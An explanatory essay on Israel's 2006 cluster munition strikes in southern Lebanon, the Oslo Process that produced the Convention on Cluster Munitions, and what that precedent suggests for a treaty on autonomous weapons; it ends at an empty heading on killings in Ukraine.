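# Israel's 2006 cluster strikes in Lebanon and the Oslo Process as a precedent for banning autonomous weapons and dangerous AI

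## What the 2006 cluster strikes were and what they left behind

In the summer of 2006, Israel fought a 34-day war with Hezbollah, an armed group in southern Lebanon that also held seats in the Lebanese parliament and cabinet. Israeli guns and rocket launchers fired cluster munitions that scattered millions of small explosives over the south of the country, most heavily in the last days before the ceasefire. A large share of them did not explode. In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo agreed to conclude a treaty against such weapons. That treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, was adopted in May 2008.

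The strikes can easily be read as the cause of the cluster munitions treaty, and Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, encouraged that reading early. In an October 2006 reply to a member of parliament, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Efforts to Address Cluster Munitions*, he wrote that Lebanon "clearly demonstrates" a need for stronger law and that Norway would take the lead. This reading suggests a larger claim, that a comparable episode of harm could lead to a treaty on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) or on dangerous AI in general.

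Arguments of this kind often refer to focusing events and warning shots. A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that moves an issue up the political agenda. In writing on AI, a warning shot is an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future danger credible. The difference matters for the comparison because the unexploded bomblets in Lebanon were the harm that the treaty addressed, whereas people who witness a warning shot must still infer the future danger.

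### How the weapon works and how it fails

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in flight and scatters many small explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. Armies value it against targets that move or whose position they know only roughly. Israel heavily used the American M26 rocket in 2006, which holds 644 submunitions. A volley of six releases 3,864 of them over a circle about a kilometre in radius, according to Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon* (2008), the most detailed field investigation of the strikes.

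Most of the submunitions that fell on Lebanon were metal cylinders about the size of a battery, each with a white ribbon at the top. As the cylinder drops, the ribbon unfurls, releases the firing pin and turns the explosive charge to face the ground. A hard landing should then set off the charge, which drives a copper cone through armour and breaks the casing into fragments that kill people. The cylinder may fail to explode if it is damaged in the air, lands in soft soil or catches in a tree. The failure rate is the share of submunitions that do not explode as designed and stay dangerous on the ground.

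A dud of this kind can explode when someone picks it up, steps on it or hits it with a plough, which is why Human Rights Watch describes the fields and gardens of southern Lebanon as de facto minefields. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie 2009) disputes the comparison. The book is a history of the treaty, published by the UN's disarmament research institute with Norwegian funding. It argues that mines are designed to explode later and do so reliably, whereas a dud is a malfunction and therefore unpredictable. Borrie saw one in a wheat field that farmers had reportedly ploughed a dozen times or more since the war. The distinction is little comfort to the farmer, but it matters legally because a state that scatters mines intends the later explosions, while a state that scatters duds may not.

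### The war and its last three days

On 12 July 2006 Hezbollah fired rockets at the Israeli town of Shlomi and ambushed an Israeli patrol across the border, killing three soldiers and capturing two. Israel responded with air strikes throughout Lebanon and a naval blockade, and later with ground operations in the south. Hezbollah fired nearly 4,000 rockets into Israel during the war. Israel used cluster munitions from early in the war. On 19 July cluster shells hit the village of Blida, killing a 60-year-old woman and wounding at least 12 people, several of them children sheltering in a basement.

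On 11 August, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1701, which called for a full cessation of hostilities. Lebanon's cabinet accepted it on 12 August and Israel's on 13 August, with the ceasefire due at 8 a.m. on 14 August. Before it took effect, Israeli bombing and shelling grew heavier, and Hezbollah launched about 250 rockets on the last full day, its highest daily total. Israel fired its cluster munitions mainly in 155mm artillery shells and ground-launched rockets.

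The UN had a small mine action office in the port of Tyre, and two of its staff, Chris Clark and Tekimiti Gilbert, stayed through the war. Borrie tells much of the story through them. They had spent years clearing old minefields and the occasional cluster bomb from the 1970s or 1980s, and during the war they planned for a large but ordinary clean-up of unexploded ordnance. On the morning of the ceasefire they drove out to find a passable route for a food convoy. They noticed craters, broken bridges and big unexploded bombs, but bomblets are hard to see from a moving car.

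Civilians were already driving south, despite Israeli warnings not to return yet. Reports then began to reach Tyre, including one from a demining team that had come across unexploded submunitions on the road while travelling in a civilian convoy. On 15 August Clark went to the town of Tebnine and found submunitions "like a carpet across the centre of the town", so thick at the hospital entrance that an injured man could not get in until Clark's party had cleared a way. Gilbert saw 150 to 200 duds in the streets and gardens nearby. All were M-85s, an Israeli model, one version of which has a self-destruct device meant to prevent duds. UN teams identified ten strike sites in the first two days, and by January 2008 the count had reached 962.

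### How many fell, and how many failed

For more than two years after the strikes, Israel did not tell the UN what cluster munitions it had fired or where. Every total is therefore an outside estimate, and the best-known one, four million submunitions, is based on a guess.

The UN office in Tyre estimated that Israel fired roughly 2.6 to 4 million submunitions, not counting those in bombs dropped from aircraft. A press report had put Israel's artillery fire at 160,000 shells, and the office guessed that between a tenth and a fifth of these were cluster shells, each holding 88 submunitions, which gives 1.4 to 2.8 million. It then added 1.16 million for the 1,800 rockets that Israeli soldiers had reported to the newspaper *Haaretz*. *The Time Is Now*, Docherty's 2007 law review article arguing for a treaty, gives the upper figure as 3,975,200 and notes that it assumes 20 percent. Human Rights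 Watch raised the range to between 3.2 and 4.6 million after reservists described a further 1,000 rockets from a second battalion.

Greenberg's *IDF*, a report for the Israeli news site Ynet, put the army's total much lower, at some 2,400 cluster bombs. That is hard to believe if it covers everything, because subtracting the 1,800 rockets leaves only 600 shells, holding about 53,000 submunitions. Nearly nine in ten of those would have had to fail, since by January 2008 clearance teams had already destroyed 46,082 duds of the two types that came in the American-made shells.

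The timing is less certain than most retellings suggest. UN officials said that 90 percent of the strikes came in the last 72 hours. Clark based this on his own observations during the war, conversations with residents and the scarcity of earlier reports. UN observers' logs broadly support it, showing that artillery and other fire missions rose from an average of 2,000 a day to about 6,000 in the last three days. But reservists told Human Rights Watch that most of the rocket-launcher attacks came before the final 72 hours, and that their own unit fired most in the third week and then ran short of ammunition. Rockets carried between 29 and 45 percent of the submunitions in the UN's total. If most of those rockets were fired earlier, 90 percent cannot be the share of submunitions, though it may well be right for strike sites. Some Israeli officials denied to UN investigators that even a majority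 fell at the end. Years later, L'Orient Today's *Is Israel using cluster bombs in Lebanon* repeated a former foreign minister's recollection that all four million submunitions fell in the last 72 hours.

Clark compared the duds that teams found with the number of strikes and projected an average failure rate of 25 percent, and up to 70 percent in some places. An Israeli military lawyer, Major Dorit Tuval, told Human Rights Watch that the rate was below 10 percent. There are good reasons to expect a high rate, since some of the air-dropped bombs carried loading dates from 1973 and crews fired some rockets at short ranges, which increases the number of duds. Israeli soldiers also said they were trained to assume a 15 percent failure rate for the M26's submunitions, whatever the manufacturer claimed.

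The dispute over the failure rate matters less at this scale, because even a low rate leaves many unexploded submunitions. A rate of 1 percent, the standard that several governments had set for new purchases, would leave 40,000 of four million submunitions on the ground. A rate of 10 percent would leave 400,000, and 25 percent would leave a million.

| Failure rate | Duds if 2.6 million fell | Duds if 4 million fell | Duds if 4.6 million fell |
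|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26,000 | 40,000 | 46,000 |
| 10% | 260,000 | 400,000 | 460,000 |
| 25% | 650,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,150,000 |

The UN said that "hundreds of thousands" of submunitions, possibly up to a million, were left unexploded. Clearance teams had destroyed about 140,000 by January 2008, or 3.5 percent of four million, and in 2009 UN experts suspected that as many as 50,000 remained in the areas that most needed clearing. The true total was certainly higher, because Hezbollah, villagers and hired labourers removed an unknown number by hand and the Lebanese Army kept no detailed records of its early work. Even so, these figures are far enough below a million to suggest that fewer submunitions fell than the upper estimate implies, or that fewer failed. A figure in the low hundreds of thousands seems safer than a million.

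The casualty figures are firmer, because hospitals and two separate offices kept lists. The UN office recorded 192 civilian casualties from submunitions between the ceasefire and mid-January 2008, including 20 deaths. The Landmines Resource Center in Beirut counted 239 over nearly the same period. About a third of the people on the UN list were under 18; children mistook the ribboned cylinders for toys or, in one case, a perfume bottle. The first week was the worst, with 45 civilian casualties. Borrie reports that by the end of September 2008 the civilian total had reached 215, and clearance work had killed 14 people and injured 41. We don't know how many people the strikes killed during the war itself, though most residents had fled or taken shelter by the time the fire was heaviest.

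Borrie thinks the toll could have been worse without the mine clearance organisation that already existed in the south. Much of the damage was economic. People came home at harvest time to groves and tobacco fields they could not safely enter. The British group Landmine Action estimated the cost of lost crops, clearance, deaths and injuries at between $154 million and $233 million.

### The legal dispute

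No treaty in force in 2006 banned cluster munitions, so the argument was about how Israel had used them. The law of war requires an attacker to aim at military objectives and forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

Human Rights Watch concluded that the strikes broke both rules and that some may have been war crimes, depending on what commanders knew. Its researchers visited more than 40 towns and villages and found clear evidence of Hezbollah forces in only one. They conceded that this could not settle the matter, since most possible witnesses had fled or were hiding indoors. Their stronger argument concerns the aftermath: with a ceasefire days away, anyone could foresee that families would return to ground strewn with duds. (Human Rights Watch was also a party to the debate, as co-chair of the Cluster Munition Coalition,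 which campaigned for the ban.)

Israel replied that it aimed at rocket-launching sites. Hezbollah hid its launchers in dense vegetation and sometimes in villages, and fired at Israeli towns. Radar could locate a launch only roughly, and the crew would soon be gone, so the army needed a weapon that covered an area. Israel said that most of its fire fell on open ground, that it had warned civilians to leave, and that it fired on villages only when it believed them almost empty. This is a serious defence of the attacks themselves, at least of strikes made in response to a particular launch. It is a much weaker defence of leaving duds behind. One army lawyer called the duds a "solvable" problem if civilians stayed away until the ground was clear, but civilians were never likely to stay away in harvest season.

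The army investigated itself twice, as Human Rights Watch's *Israel's Statements on the Use of Cluster Munitions* recounts. The first inquiry, in November 2006, found that some units had departed from the chief of staff's orders, reportedly by firing into populated areas. On 24 December 2007 the military advocate general, Avihai Mandelblit, accepted that units had deviated from orders but held that the fire was lawful and brought no charges. The army published neither the full reports nor the evidence. By then, two UN inquiries had found the fire unlawful. One also said that Israel had deliberately turned farmland into "no go" areas, but it did not cite evidence of intent.

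Criticism also came from inside Israel. The Winograd Commission, which the government had set up to examine the conduct of the war, published its final report in January 2008. *Army urged to review inadequate cluster bomb rules*, by Izenberg and Paul, reports that the commission found the army's rules unclear and that they did not cover villages that residents had abandoned and Hezbollah was using to launch rockets. AFP's *Israel should limit use of cluster bombs* (2008) quotes the commission's advice to restrict the weapon to "military objectives that justify their use". Press accounts conflict on whether the commission thought the law had been broken. *Winograd Acknowledges Israeli War Crimes* (Yoaz, 2008), a *Haaretz* report reposted under an activist's headline, says it found that the army's current practice did not conform to international law, while other coverage says it found no violation.

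Hezbollah used cluster munitions too. Human Rights Watch documented Chinese-made 122mm cluster rockets fired into northern Israel, a tiny share of what either side fired. Borrie finds that Hezbollah deliberately aimed its rockets at civilians and could not aim them precisely at anything else, so its legal position was, if anything, weaker than Israel's. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, quoted in Reuters' *Human Rights Watch says Hezbollah used cluster munitions against Israel* (2006), called it the group's first known use of the weapon and one of very few by any non-state armed group.

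## How the strikes led to a treaty, and how much they caused

In October 2005, nine months before the war in Lebanon began, Norway's government promised to work for an international ban on cluster bombs. The strikes therefore cannot be why Norway wanted a treaty, but they may be why other governments joined it and why it banned as much as it did.

### Norway and Belgium before the war

NATO aircraft dropped cluster bombs on Kosovo in 1999. The duds revived old concerns in Norway, which had recently helped negotiate the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In June 2001 the Norwegian parliament passed a motion telling the government to support international efforts that might lead to a ban on cluster bombs. The new cabinet that took office that October showed little enthusiasm. Borrie, who attended many of the later meetings, thinks the issue might have faded if not for an embarrassment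 at home.

On 7 October 2002, two F-16 jets on a joint exercise each dropped a cluster bomb on the army's firing range at Hjerkinn, in one of the most scenic parts of Norway. One bomb landed about 300 metres short of its target and the other 400 metres beyond it. The defence minister had not known that the exercise involved cluster bombs. Within three weeks the military had banned their use on Norwegian soil, and the government later scrapped its old stock of air-dropped cluster bombs. But the army kept 53,000 artillery shells full of submunitions, which it called "cargo ammunition" and insisted were a different kind of weapon. In 2004 Norway announced that it would accept no submunition with a failure rate above 1 percent, and it was confident that these shells met the standard.

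The next push came from Norway's state petroleum fund, one of the world's largest public investment funds. In June 2005 its ethics council advised it to exclude companies that made key components of cluster weapons, among them Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, and the government agreed. Borrie doubts that this cost the companies much. But the decision exposed a gap in Norwegian policy, because the council's reasoning applied equally well to the army's own shells.

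A coalition of Labour, the Socialist Left and the Centre Party then came to power after the September 2005 election, with the pledge in its governing platform. Støre, the new foreign minister, had headed the Norwegian Red Cross, where Grethe Østern, a member of his staff, briefed him on the harm cluster munitions did.

On 16 February 2006 Belgium's lower house passed the world's first national ban on cluster munitions by 112 votes to 2, with 22 abstentions, after months of lobbying by the aid group Handicap International and despite resistance from Belgian arms makers. A second law soon exempted certain weapons designed only to pierce armoured vehicles. Belgian diplomats seemed embarrassed by the ban and did not want to lead an international campaign, which left that role to Norway. In March the Norwegian foreign ministry set up a special project to pursue the pledge, led by Steffen Kongstad,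 a diplomat who had worked on the mine treaty.

Meanwhile Østern had moved to Norwegian People's Aid, a group that clears mines and unexploded bombs. She and Tormod Strand, a reporter for the national broadcaster, investigated the "cargo ammunition". Outside experts confirmed that the shells were cluster munitions, and that one of the two types carried the Israeli M-85 under a German name. The revelation embarrassed the government, and on 13 June 2006, a month before the war began, the defence minister suspended use of the shells until new tests in September.

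### A forum that one state could block

Governments discussed weapons such as cluster munitions in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework treaty of 1980 to which members add protocols on particular weapons. Members decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. In 2003 they adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war, but it contained nothing specific to cluster munitions. In November 2005 China and Russia rejected a protocol on anti-vehicle mines that the United States and many others wanted. China, Russia, India and Pakistan also saw no need for new rules on cluster munitions.

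Kongstad had watched the CCW produce disappointing rules on anti-personnel mines in 1996. A group of states then negotiated a full ban outside the CCW within about a year. He suspected that a ban on cluster munitions would also have to be negotiated outside it.

At a meeting in London in March 2006, Borrie warned that the worst result of the CCW's review conference that November would be a mandate merely to discuss cluster munitions, because the discussions would occupy everyone for years. The Irish and Swedish delegates strongly opposed anything that might undermine the CCW, and most of the other governments there, except Norway's, were nervous about even discussing a separate process.

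### What changed in the autumn of 2006

The war did not immediately transform the diplomacy. When CCW experts met in Geneva at the end of August, the European Union's joint statement on explosive remnants of war did not mention Lebanon, and neither did many national statements. The reaction outside the meeting was much sharper. A *New York Times* editorial on 26 August pointed out that most of the duds found so far were American-made, and on 30 August the UN's humanitarian chief, Jan Egeland, called the use of the weapon "shocking and completely immoral".

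In early September Clark's superior ordered him to leave the clearance work in Tyre, and he reluctantly made the two-day journey to Geneva. At a lunchtime session organised by the Cluster Munition Coalition, he showed delegates slides of submunitions in village centres, trees and houses. Clark later called the presentation "the start point" that gave campaigners enough weight to take the issue out of the CCW. By the end of the session Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden had formally proposed negotiating a binding agreement on cluster munitions inside the CCW. Norway did not co-sponsor the proposal, because it did not want to be locked into the CCW.

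New Zealand is the clearest case of a government that changed its position because of Lebanon. Phil Goff, its minister for both defence and disarmament, received reports from New Zealand bomb disposal troops working there and concluded that the weapons littering the ground should be outlawed. A New Zealand diplomat told Borrie that the aim shifted from doing something within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to supporting a binding agreement "in any form".

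### The M-85 and the 1 percent standard

Governments that wanted to keep cluster munitions usually conceded that some types were bad because they were old, inaccurate or prone to fail. They proposed to regulate those types and keep the rest. Their best example of a type worth keeping was the self-destructing version of the M-85. Britain, which also had it, told the CCW in March 2005 that no more than 1 percent would fail.

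Tests soon put that figure in doubt. British trials in late 2005 gave a failure rate of 2.3 percent, and Norwegian trials the same year also exceeded 2 percent. The September 2006 tests at Hjerkinn were the most thorough Norway had ever run. Crews fired 192 shells holding 9,408 bomblets onto a purpose-built field of sand and gravel, in perfect conditions, while sensors recorded each detonation. They counted 104 duds, a rate of 1.11 percent.

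On its own, a miss that small might have led only to a demand for slightly better fuzes. But reports from Lebanon suggested a much higher failure rate, and in late October Ove Dullum, a physicist at the defence institute that carried out the tests, went there to check. He argued with Clark on the first day, but after visiting the strike sites he "had to admit that Chris was right". He first estimated a failure rate of 5 to 10 percent. A fuller study that he wrote with Østern and Colin King, a former British army bomb disposal expert, put it at about 10 percent.

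Each of the Norwegian test shells held 49 bomblets. Two shells would leave about one dud at the failure rate measured at Hjerkinn and about ten at the rate measured in Lebanon.

This was a serious problem for any treaty based on a failure rate, because such a treaty needs a test that can show in advance which submunitions are acceptable. The best available test had understated the failure rate of the best available submunition, the M-85, by a factor of about nine. A government could honestly certify its stock at 1 percent and still leave ten times as many duds as it expected. If the M-85 could not meet the standard in use, assurances about less reliable types were hard to believe.

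The study covered one type of cluster munition in one war, and the Israeli lots were slightly older than the Norwegian ones. Norwegian People's Aid was also campaigning for a ban, but the best evidence against bias is that Dullum, who worked on the study, began by defending the weapon. The findings did not settle whether cluster munitions were unacceptable at the moment of attack. The Norwegian military was never fully persuaded that they were, and it supported a ban because of the duds.

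### From Geneva to Dublin

On 3 November 2006, four days before the CCW review conference opened, Norway extended its moratorium until an international ban could be achieved. At the conference, Sweden gathered 25 states behind a call to prohibit cluster munitions that were unreliable or inaccurate. Britain worked out a much weaker text with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. It provided for one more expert meeting on how existing law applied to weapons that leave explosive remnants, "with particular focus on cluster munitions". The need for consensus favoured the weaker text, and the conference adopted it. Borrie had warned against this result in March.

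On the second-to-last day, Støre announced that Norway would hold a conference in Oslo to start work on a ban. The head of the American delegation said that the United States was "disappointed", and British diplomats, who had spent the week putting together their compromise, were furious.

The negotiations that followed, known as the Oslo Process, began on 22 February 2007. Kongstad's team had hoped about 30 governments would attend, and 49 did. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and Brazil did not attend. Forty-six of the 49, all but Japan, Poland and Romania, endorsed a declaration promising a treaty by the end of 2008.

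Governments that signed the declaration promised to prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", but its drafters deliberately did not specify which ones those were. Norway's invitation had referred to "those" cluster munitions that cause such harm, which implied that others did not, and the drafters dropped the word "those". Governments that hoped to keep their M-85s could therefore sign alongside those that wanted to ban all cluster munitions.

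The argument over the definition reached a critical point in Vienna in December 2007, after a round of talks in Lima that May. By then 138 states were taking part. A new draft defined a cluster munition as any munition that releases explosive submunitions, banned all of them, and left three blank lines for possible exceptions. Any government that wanted an exception now had to justify it. France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Britain argued that accurate and reliable types should stay legal. Dullum, Østern and King's study was released at the same conference, and Borrie judged that it effectively settled that governments seeking exceptions had the burden of proof.

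After a further conference in Wellington in February 2008, the final negotiations opened in Dublin in May. The Irish chairman, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, presented a complete text on 28 May and refused to reopen it, except to add one word. Lebanon would not agree unless the treaty "strongly" encouraged countries that had used cluster munitions to help with clearance, where the draft merely encouraged them. Britain thought the extra word was poor drafting, but the government in London agreed to it after a two-minute telephone call. On 30 May, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It opened for signature in Oslo on 3 December 2008, and Corsi's *Towards Peace Through Legal Innovation* counts 94 signatories by the following day.

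Pressure from the Oslo Process pushed the CCW's members into negotiating on cluster munitions in 2008. The talks collapsed in late 2011, according to Borrie's doctoral thesis, *Understanding International Efforts to Address the Humanitarian Impacts of Cluster Munitions, 2003-08* (2012). More than 50 states, most of them already in the new treaty, thought the draft would undermine that treaty. They blocked the draft by refusing to join consensus, under the same rule that had long protected cluster munitions.

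### What the treaty bans and what it leaves out

Member states may never use, produce, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions, or help anyone else do so. The treaty defines the weapon as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. According to *Cluster Munitions*, a unit of an online course on arms control, the definition excludes munitions that release flares, smoke or chaff, and those made only for air defence or to produce electrical or electronic effects. It also excludes mines, because other treaties cover them.

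The contested exception is for weapons that avoid both "indiscriminate area effects" and the risks from duds. To qualify, a munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions. Each of these must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target, and have both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, artillery shells whose submunitions seek out vehicles, remain legal. The American CBU-97 also uses sensors to find its targets, but it is banned because it does not meet all the conditions. Norway's M-85 shell, which carries 49 bomblets, is banned for the same reason.

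Docherty (2009), in *Breaking New Ground*, calls the ban comprehensive, and it is for the types used in Lebanon. However, Article 21 makes one large concession to military alliances by letting members take part in operations with countries outside the treaty that might use cluster munitions. Canada, Britain and others insisted on this because of their ties to the United States. Campaigners tried until the last afternoon of negotiations to narrow the article, but failed. The treaty is otherwise demanding. Members must destroy their stocks within eight years and clear contaminated land within ten, though extensions are possible, and they must assist victims.

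### How much of this was due to Lebanon

The main evidence that the strikes had a large effect is what the people involved said and how quickly governments moved. Støre cited Lebanon when he committed Norway to leading the effort, and Clark traced the start of the whole process to his own slides. Garcia (2012), in *Banning Evil*, credits the war with raising the issue on the international agenda and adding momentum. In March 2006, most governments at the London meeting were uneasy about any process outside the CCW, but eleven months later 46 governments had signed up to one.

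Such testimony deserves some caution, because a minister who has already decided on a policy will naturally cite the most recent outrage in its favour, and Støre's government had decided a year earlier. Borrie finds that even before the war it was becoming "abundantly clear" to Norwegian policymakers that they would have to pursue a ban outside the CCW. Without the war, the CCW would very probably still have failed in November 2006, because the states that opposed new rules had done so for years and Lebanon did not change their minds. Norway would still have had its pledge, its project team and a good reason to negotiate elsewhere.

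Earlier wars also suggest that suffering on this scale does not produce treaties by itself. Laos is the most heavily contaminated country in the world, and its people had lived with American submunitions for more than thirty years when the treaty was signed. In 1974, Sweden proposed restrictions on anti-personnel weapons, including cluster munitions, with Norway as a co-sponsor, but the proposal failed. Rosert (2018), in *Salience and the emergence of international norms*, examines whether the attention each weapon received explains why the CCW went on to restrict incendiary weapons such as napalm but not cluster munitions. Rosert's dissertation, which the Frankfurt peace research institute HSFK describes in *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, tests whether the rules against incendiary weapons and landmines themselves held back a rule against cluster munitions.

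Iraq is the most telling comparison because British forces fired the same submunition, the M-85, there in 2003. Human Rights Watch described ground-launched cluster munitions as one of the major threats to civilians in that war. There were already signs that the M-85 had a significant failure rate, yet two years later British officials were still promising a rate of 1 percent. No treaty followed, though campaigners founded the Cluster Munition Coalition in November 2003. Lebanon was worse in scale, but it also came at a better time for a treaty, because by 2006 the coalition had spent three years making its case and a rich government had promised to act.

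The strikes in Lebanon probably affected what the treaty banned more than whether there was a treaty. Norway would likely have started a process without the war, perhaps later and with fewer states. But one of Norway's two shell types passed the September 2006 tests and the other only just failed, and several of its closest allies held similar weapons. The easy compromise would have been to ban the old air-dropped bombs and exempt anything with a self-destruct device. Even in January 2007, some leading campaigners, including Human Rights Watch, preferred to call for a ban only on "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions. That compromise became much harder to defend once the M-85's performance in Lebanon was known.

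Even this effect depended on work that began before the war. Østern had been thinking about a study to discredit percentage failure rates since at least mid-May 2006, two months before the fighting started. When Norwegian People's Aid later set up a clearance programme in southern Lebanon, it asked Clark for sites where M-85s had fallen, and he agreed.

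## The Oslo Process as a model for an autonomous weapons treaty

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons, and CCW members have discussed the weapons since 2014. The consensus rule that hindered the CCW's talks on cluster munitions also hindered these. Some campaigners concluded that willing states should follow Norway's 2006 example and negotiate outside the CCW.

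### The case for leaving the CCW

The fullest version of the proposal is Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022). Its main author was Bonnie Docherty, the lawyer who had argued for a cluster munitions treaty in 2007. She repeated the report's case in an article for Just Security (2023), so the two texts are one person's argument.

Docherty complains that a few states have stopped a large majority. At the CCW's review conference in December 2021, most members wanted a binding treaty, but Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States opposed one, and the conference agreed only to keep considering proposals. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the agenda because its delegates could not travel to Geneva, and the dispute took up two of the meeting's five days. In May 2023 diplomats argued past midnight and agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that are incapable of lawful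 use, which Docherty called "a true but rather obvious statement".

She wants to copy four features of the Oslo Process. Governments had to endorse the goal of a ban before they could take full part, which kept out states that wanted to prevent one. They gave themselves less than two years to finish the treaty. At the Dublin negotiations, a two-thirds majority could decide any matter of substance. The chairman never called a vote, but the possibility of one discouraged states from holding out for the weakest text. Campaigners and survivors could also attend and speak, though they could not formally propose wording.

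Her other possible forum is the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In 2016, 123 of its members voted to open negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban, and the following year the negotiating conference adopted the treaty despite one vote against and one abstention. The drawback was that campaigners had to leave the room for the final drafting.

Some governments told Human Rights Watch privately that leaving the CCW might look like bad faith. Human Rights Watch replied that CCW members had called the convention "an appropriate framework" in 2019, which implies that there could be others. It also denied that a treaty made outside the UN would lack authority, pointing out that in 2022 the mine treaty had 164 members and the CCW had 126.

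The argument for leaving the CCW does not depend on another event like the 2006 strikes in Lebanon. *An Agenda for Action* treats those strikes as background, and the Just Security article never mentions them. Docherty wants states to leave because consensus has failed, and she wants rules in place before the weapons spread. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, comes closer to arguing from a shocking event, because he cites deaths in Ukraine as a reason to negotiate at once. But he wanted those negotiations to begin at the CCW's meeting in Geneva, and he does not invoke Oslo.

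One can therefore accept the lesson about procedure without believing that disasters produce treaties. The lesson is incomplete, however, because voting rules help a group of committed states finish a treaty but do not explain how the group forms. In 2006, forming the group took both Norway's earlier pledge and the shock of Lebanon.

### What the cluster treaty achieved without the major powers

Critics of an outside process usually object that the states that matter most would stay away. The United States, Russia, China and Israel never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and the United States and Russia are now the leading opponents of binding rules on autonomous weapons. Docherty answers that more than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions took part in the Oslo Process, and that a treaty can influence countries outside it by stigmatising the weapon. The cluster munitions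 treaty's record since 2008 partly supports both sides.

The treaty has worked well among its members. In September 2026 Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* put the membership at 124 countries. That probably includes states that have signed but not ratified, since in 2022 the organisation counted 110 full members and 13 signatories. By 2022 members had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stocks, including 178 million submunitions, more than forty times the UN's upper estimate of the number Israel fired in 2006. Human Rights Watch knew of no member that had used cluster munitions since the treaty's adoption.

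Some of those stocks were old, and armies might have scrapped them anyway. But Norway and Britain also had to give up the M-85, which both had defended as reliable, so the treaty did remove weapons that armies wanted to keep.

Cluster munitions do much more harm outside the treaty's membership. They killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, most of them in Ukraine, according to B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026), a Danish news report on the Cluster Munition Coalition's annual survey. This was the third-highest total since the survey began in 2010, and 87 percent of the victims were civilians. The survey lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as users that year, and none of them has signed the treaty.

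Reports of Israeli use are less settled. In November 2025 *The Guardian* published photographs from southern Lebanon of remnants that arms experts identified as newer Israeli cluster weapons, apparently from the war that had ended a year earlier. B.T. does not list Israel among the users for 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon/Israel* (2026) found that Hezbollah fired cluster munitions into a town in northern Israel on 4 and 15 March 2026. Lebanon's membership in the treaty did not prevent their use by an armed group on its territory.

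Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty in March 2025, arguing that it might need cluster munitions to defend itself against Russia. One departure does little damage to a treaty of this size, but it shows how a member's commitment can weaken when a hostile neighbour has made no such promise. Governments near Russia would have the same worry about autonomous weapons.

The evidence for stigma is mixed. Docherty pointed out in May 2023 that the United States had not used cluster munitions since 2003, apart from one attack in Yemen, and that NATO states had refused Ukraine's requests for them. Two months later the United States agreed to send Ukraine cluster shells. The stigma probably makes governments reluctant to use the weapon in small wars, where they have alternatives, but in Ukraine a shortage of ammunition mattered more.

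An autonomous weapons treaty could work without Russia or the United States if its aim is to stop member states from letting machines choose whom to kill, just as the cluster treaty has kept its members from using cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch also presents a treaty as the only adequate answer to an arms race. That claim is much harder to defend, because states outside the treaty would keep racing, and their progress would give members a reason to leave.

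### Why autonomy is harder to ban than a bomblet

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer raised a different objection in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020). They concluded that the campaign against autonomous weapons was unlikely to succeed because it followed a model that had worked for quite different weapons. They compared it with the earlier campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines, but not with the one against cluster munitions.

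Rosert and Sauer argue that autonomy is a function, not a category of weapon. Engineers can add it to a drone, a missile or a gun turret, and an operator may be able to switch it on and off. The same drone could have a human pilot on one flight and choose its own target on the next, so a ban on "killer robots" would not cover a definite set of machines. Landmines, by contrast, are objects that a treaty can describe and its members can count and destroy. Blinding lasers were also easy to single out, as weapons designed to destroy eyesight, and CCW members banned them in 1995 before any army had fielded them widely.

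They propose instead that states accept a positive obligation to keep human control over selecting and attacking targets, whatever weapon is used. They also advise campaigners to rely less on the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, which better technology might undermine, and more on the argument that letting a machine decide to kill is an affront to human dignity.

The contrast with the cluster treaty is even sharper than with the mine treaty, because anyone with access to a munition can count and weigh its submunitions against the cluster treaty's limits, but nobody can count or weigh autonomy. The destruction of stocks, the cluster treaty's greatest success, would also have no clear equivalent, because an army that deleted the software could reinstall it.

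The campaign's demands have since moved towards this position. *An Agenda for Action* proposes to prohibit weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and those that target people, but for all other autonomous weapons it asks for positive obligations to keep control. Docherty says "meaningful human control" requires that operators can understand and predict the system and that it operates within limits of time and area. This partly answers the objection. It would still be difficult to check whether an army kept control during a particular attack, and this matters more for a treaty of this kind than for one that bans an object. The difficulty would be the same in any forum, so it is not a reason to stay in the CCW.

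Governments banned cluster munitions after decades of documented harm, and the decisive evidence came from Lebanon. Advocates of banning autonomous weapons in advance have no comparable record of harm to cite. They predict that the weapons will kill civilians unlawfully, and their opponents can predict the opposite. At a CCW meeting in July 2022, Russia, India and the United States all argued that the weapons could reduce civilian casualties, and Russia added that machines do not panic.

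It helps to ban a weapon before armies depend on it. This worked in favor of the ban on blinding lasers, which most armies could easily do without. It is less likely to help with autonomous drones, which are especially useful when jamming cuts the link to a human pilot. The war in Ukraine has given both armies a strong reason to want them.

### The killings in Ukraine

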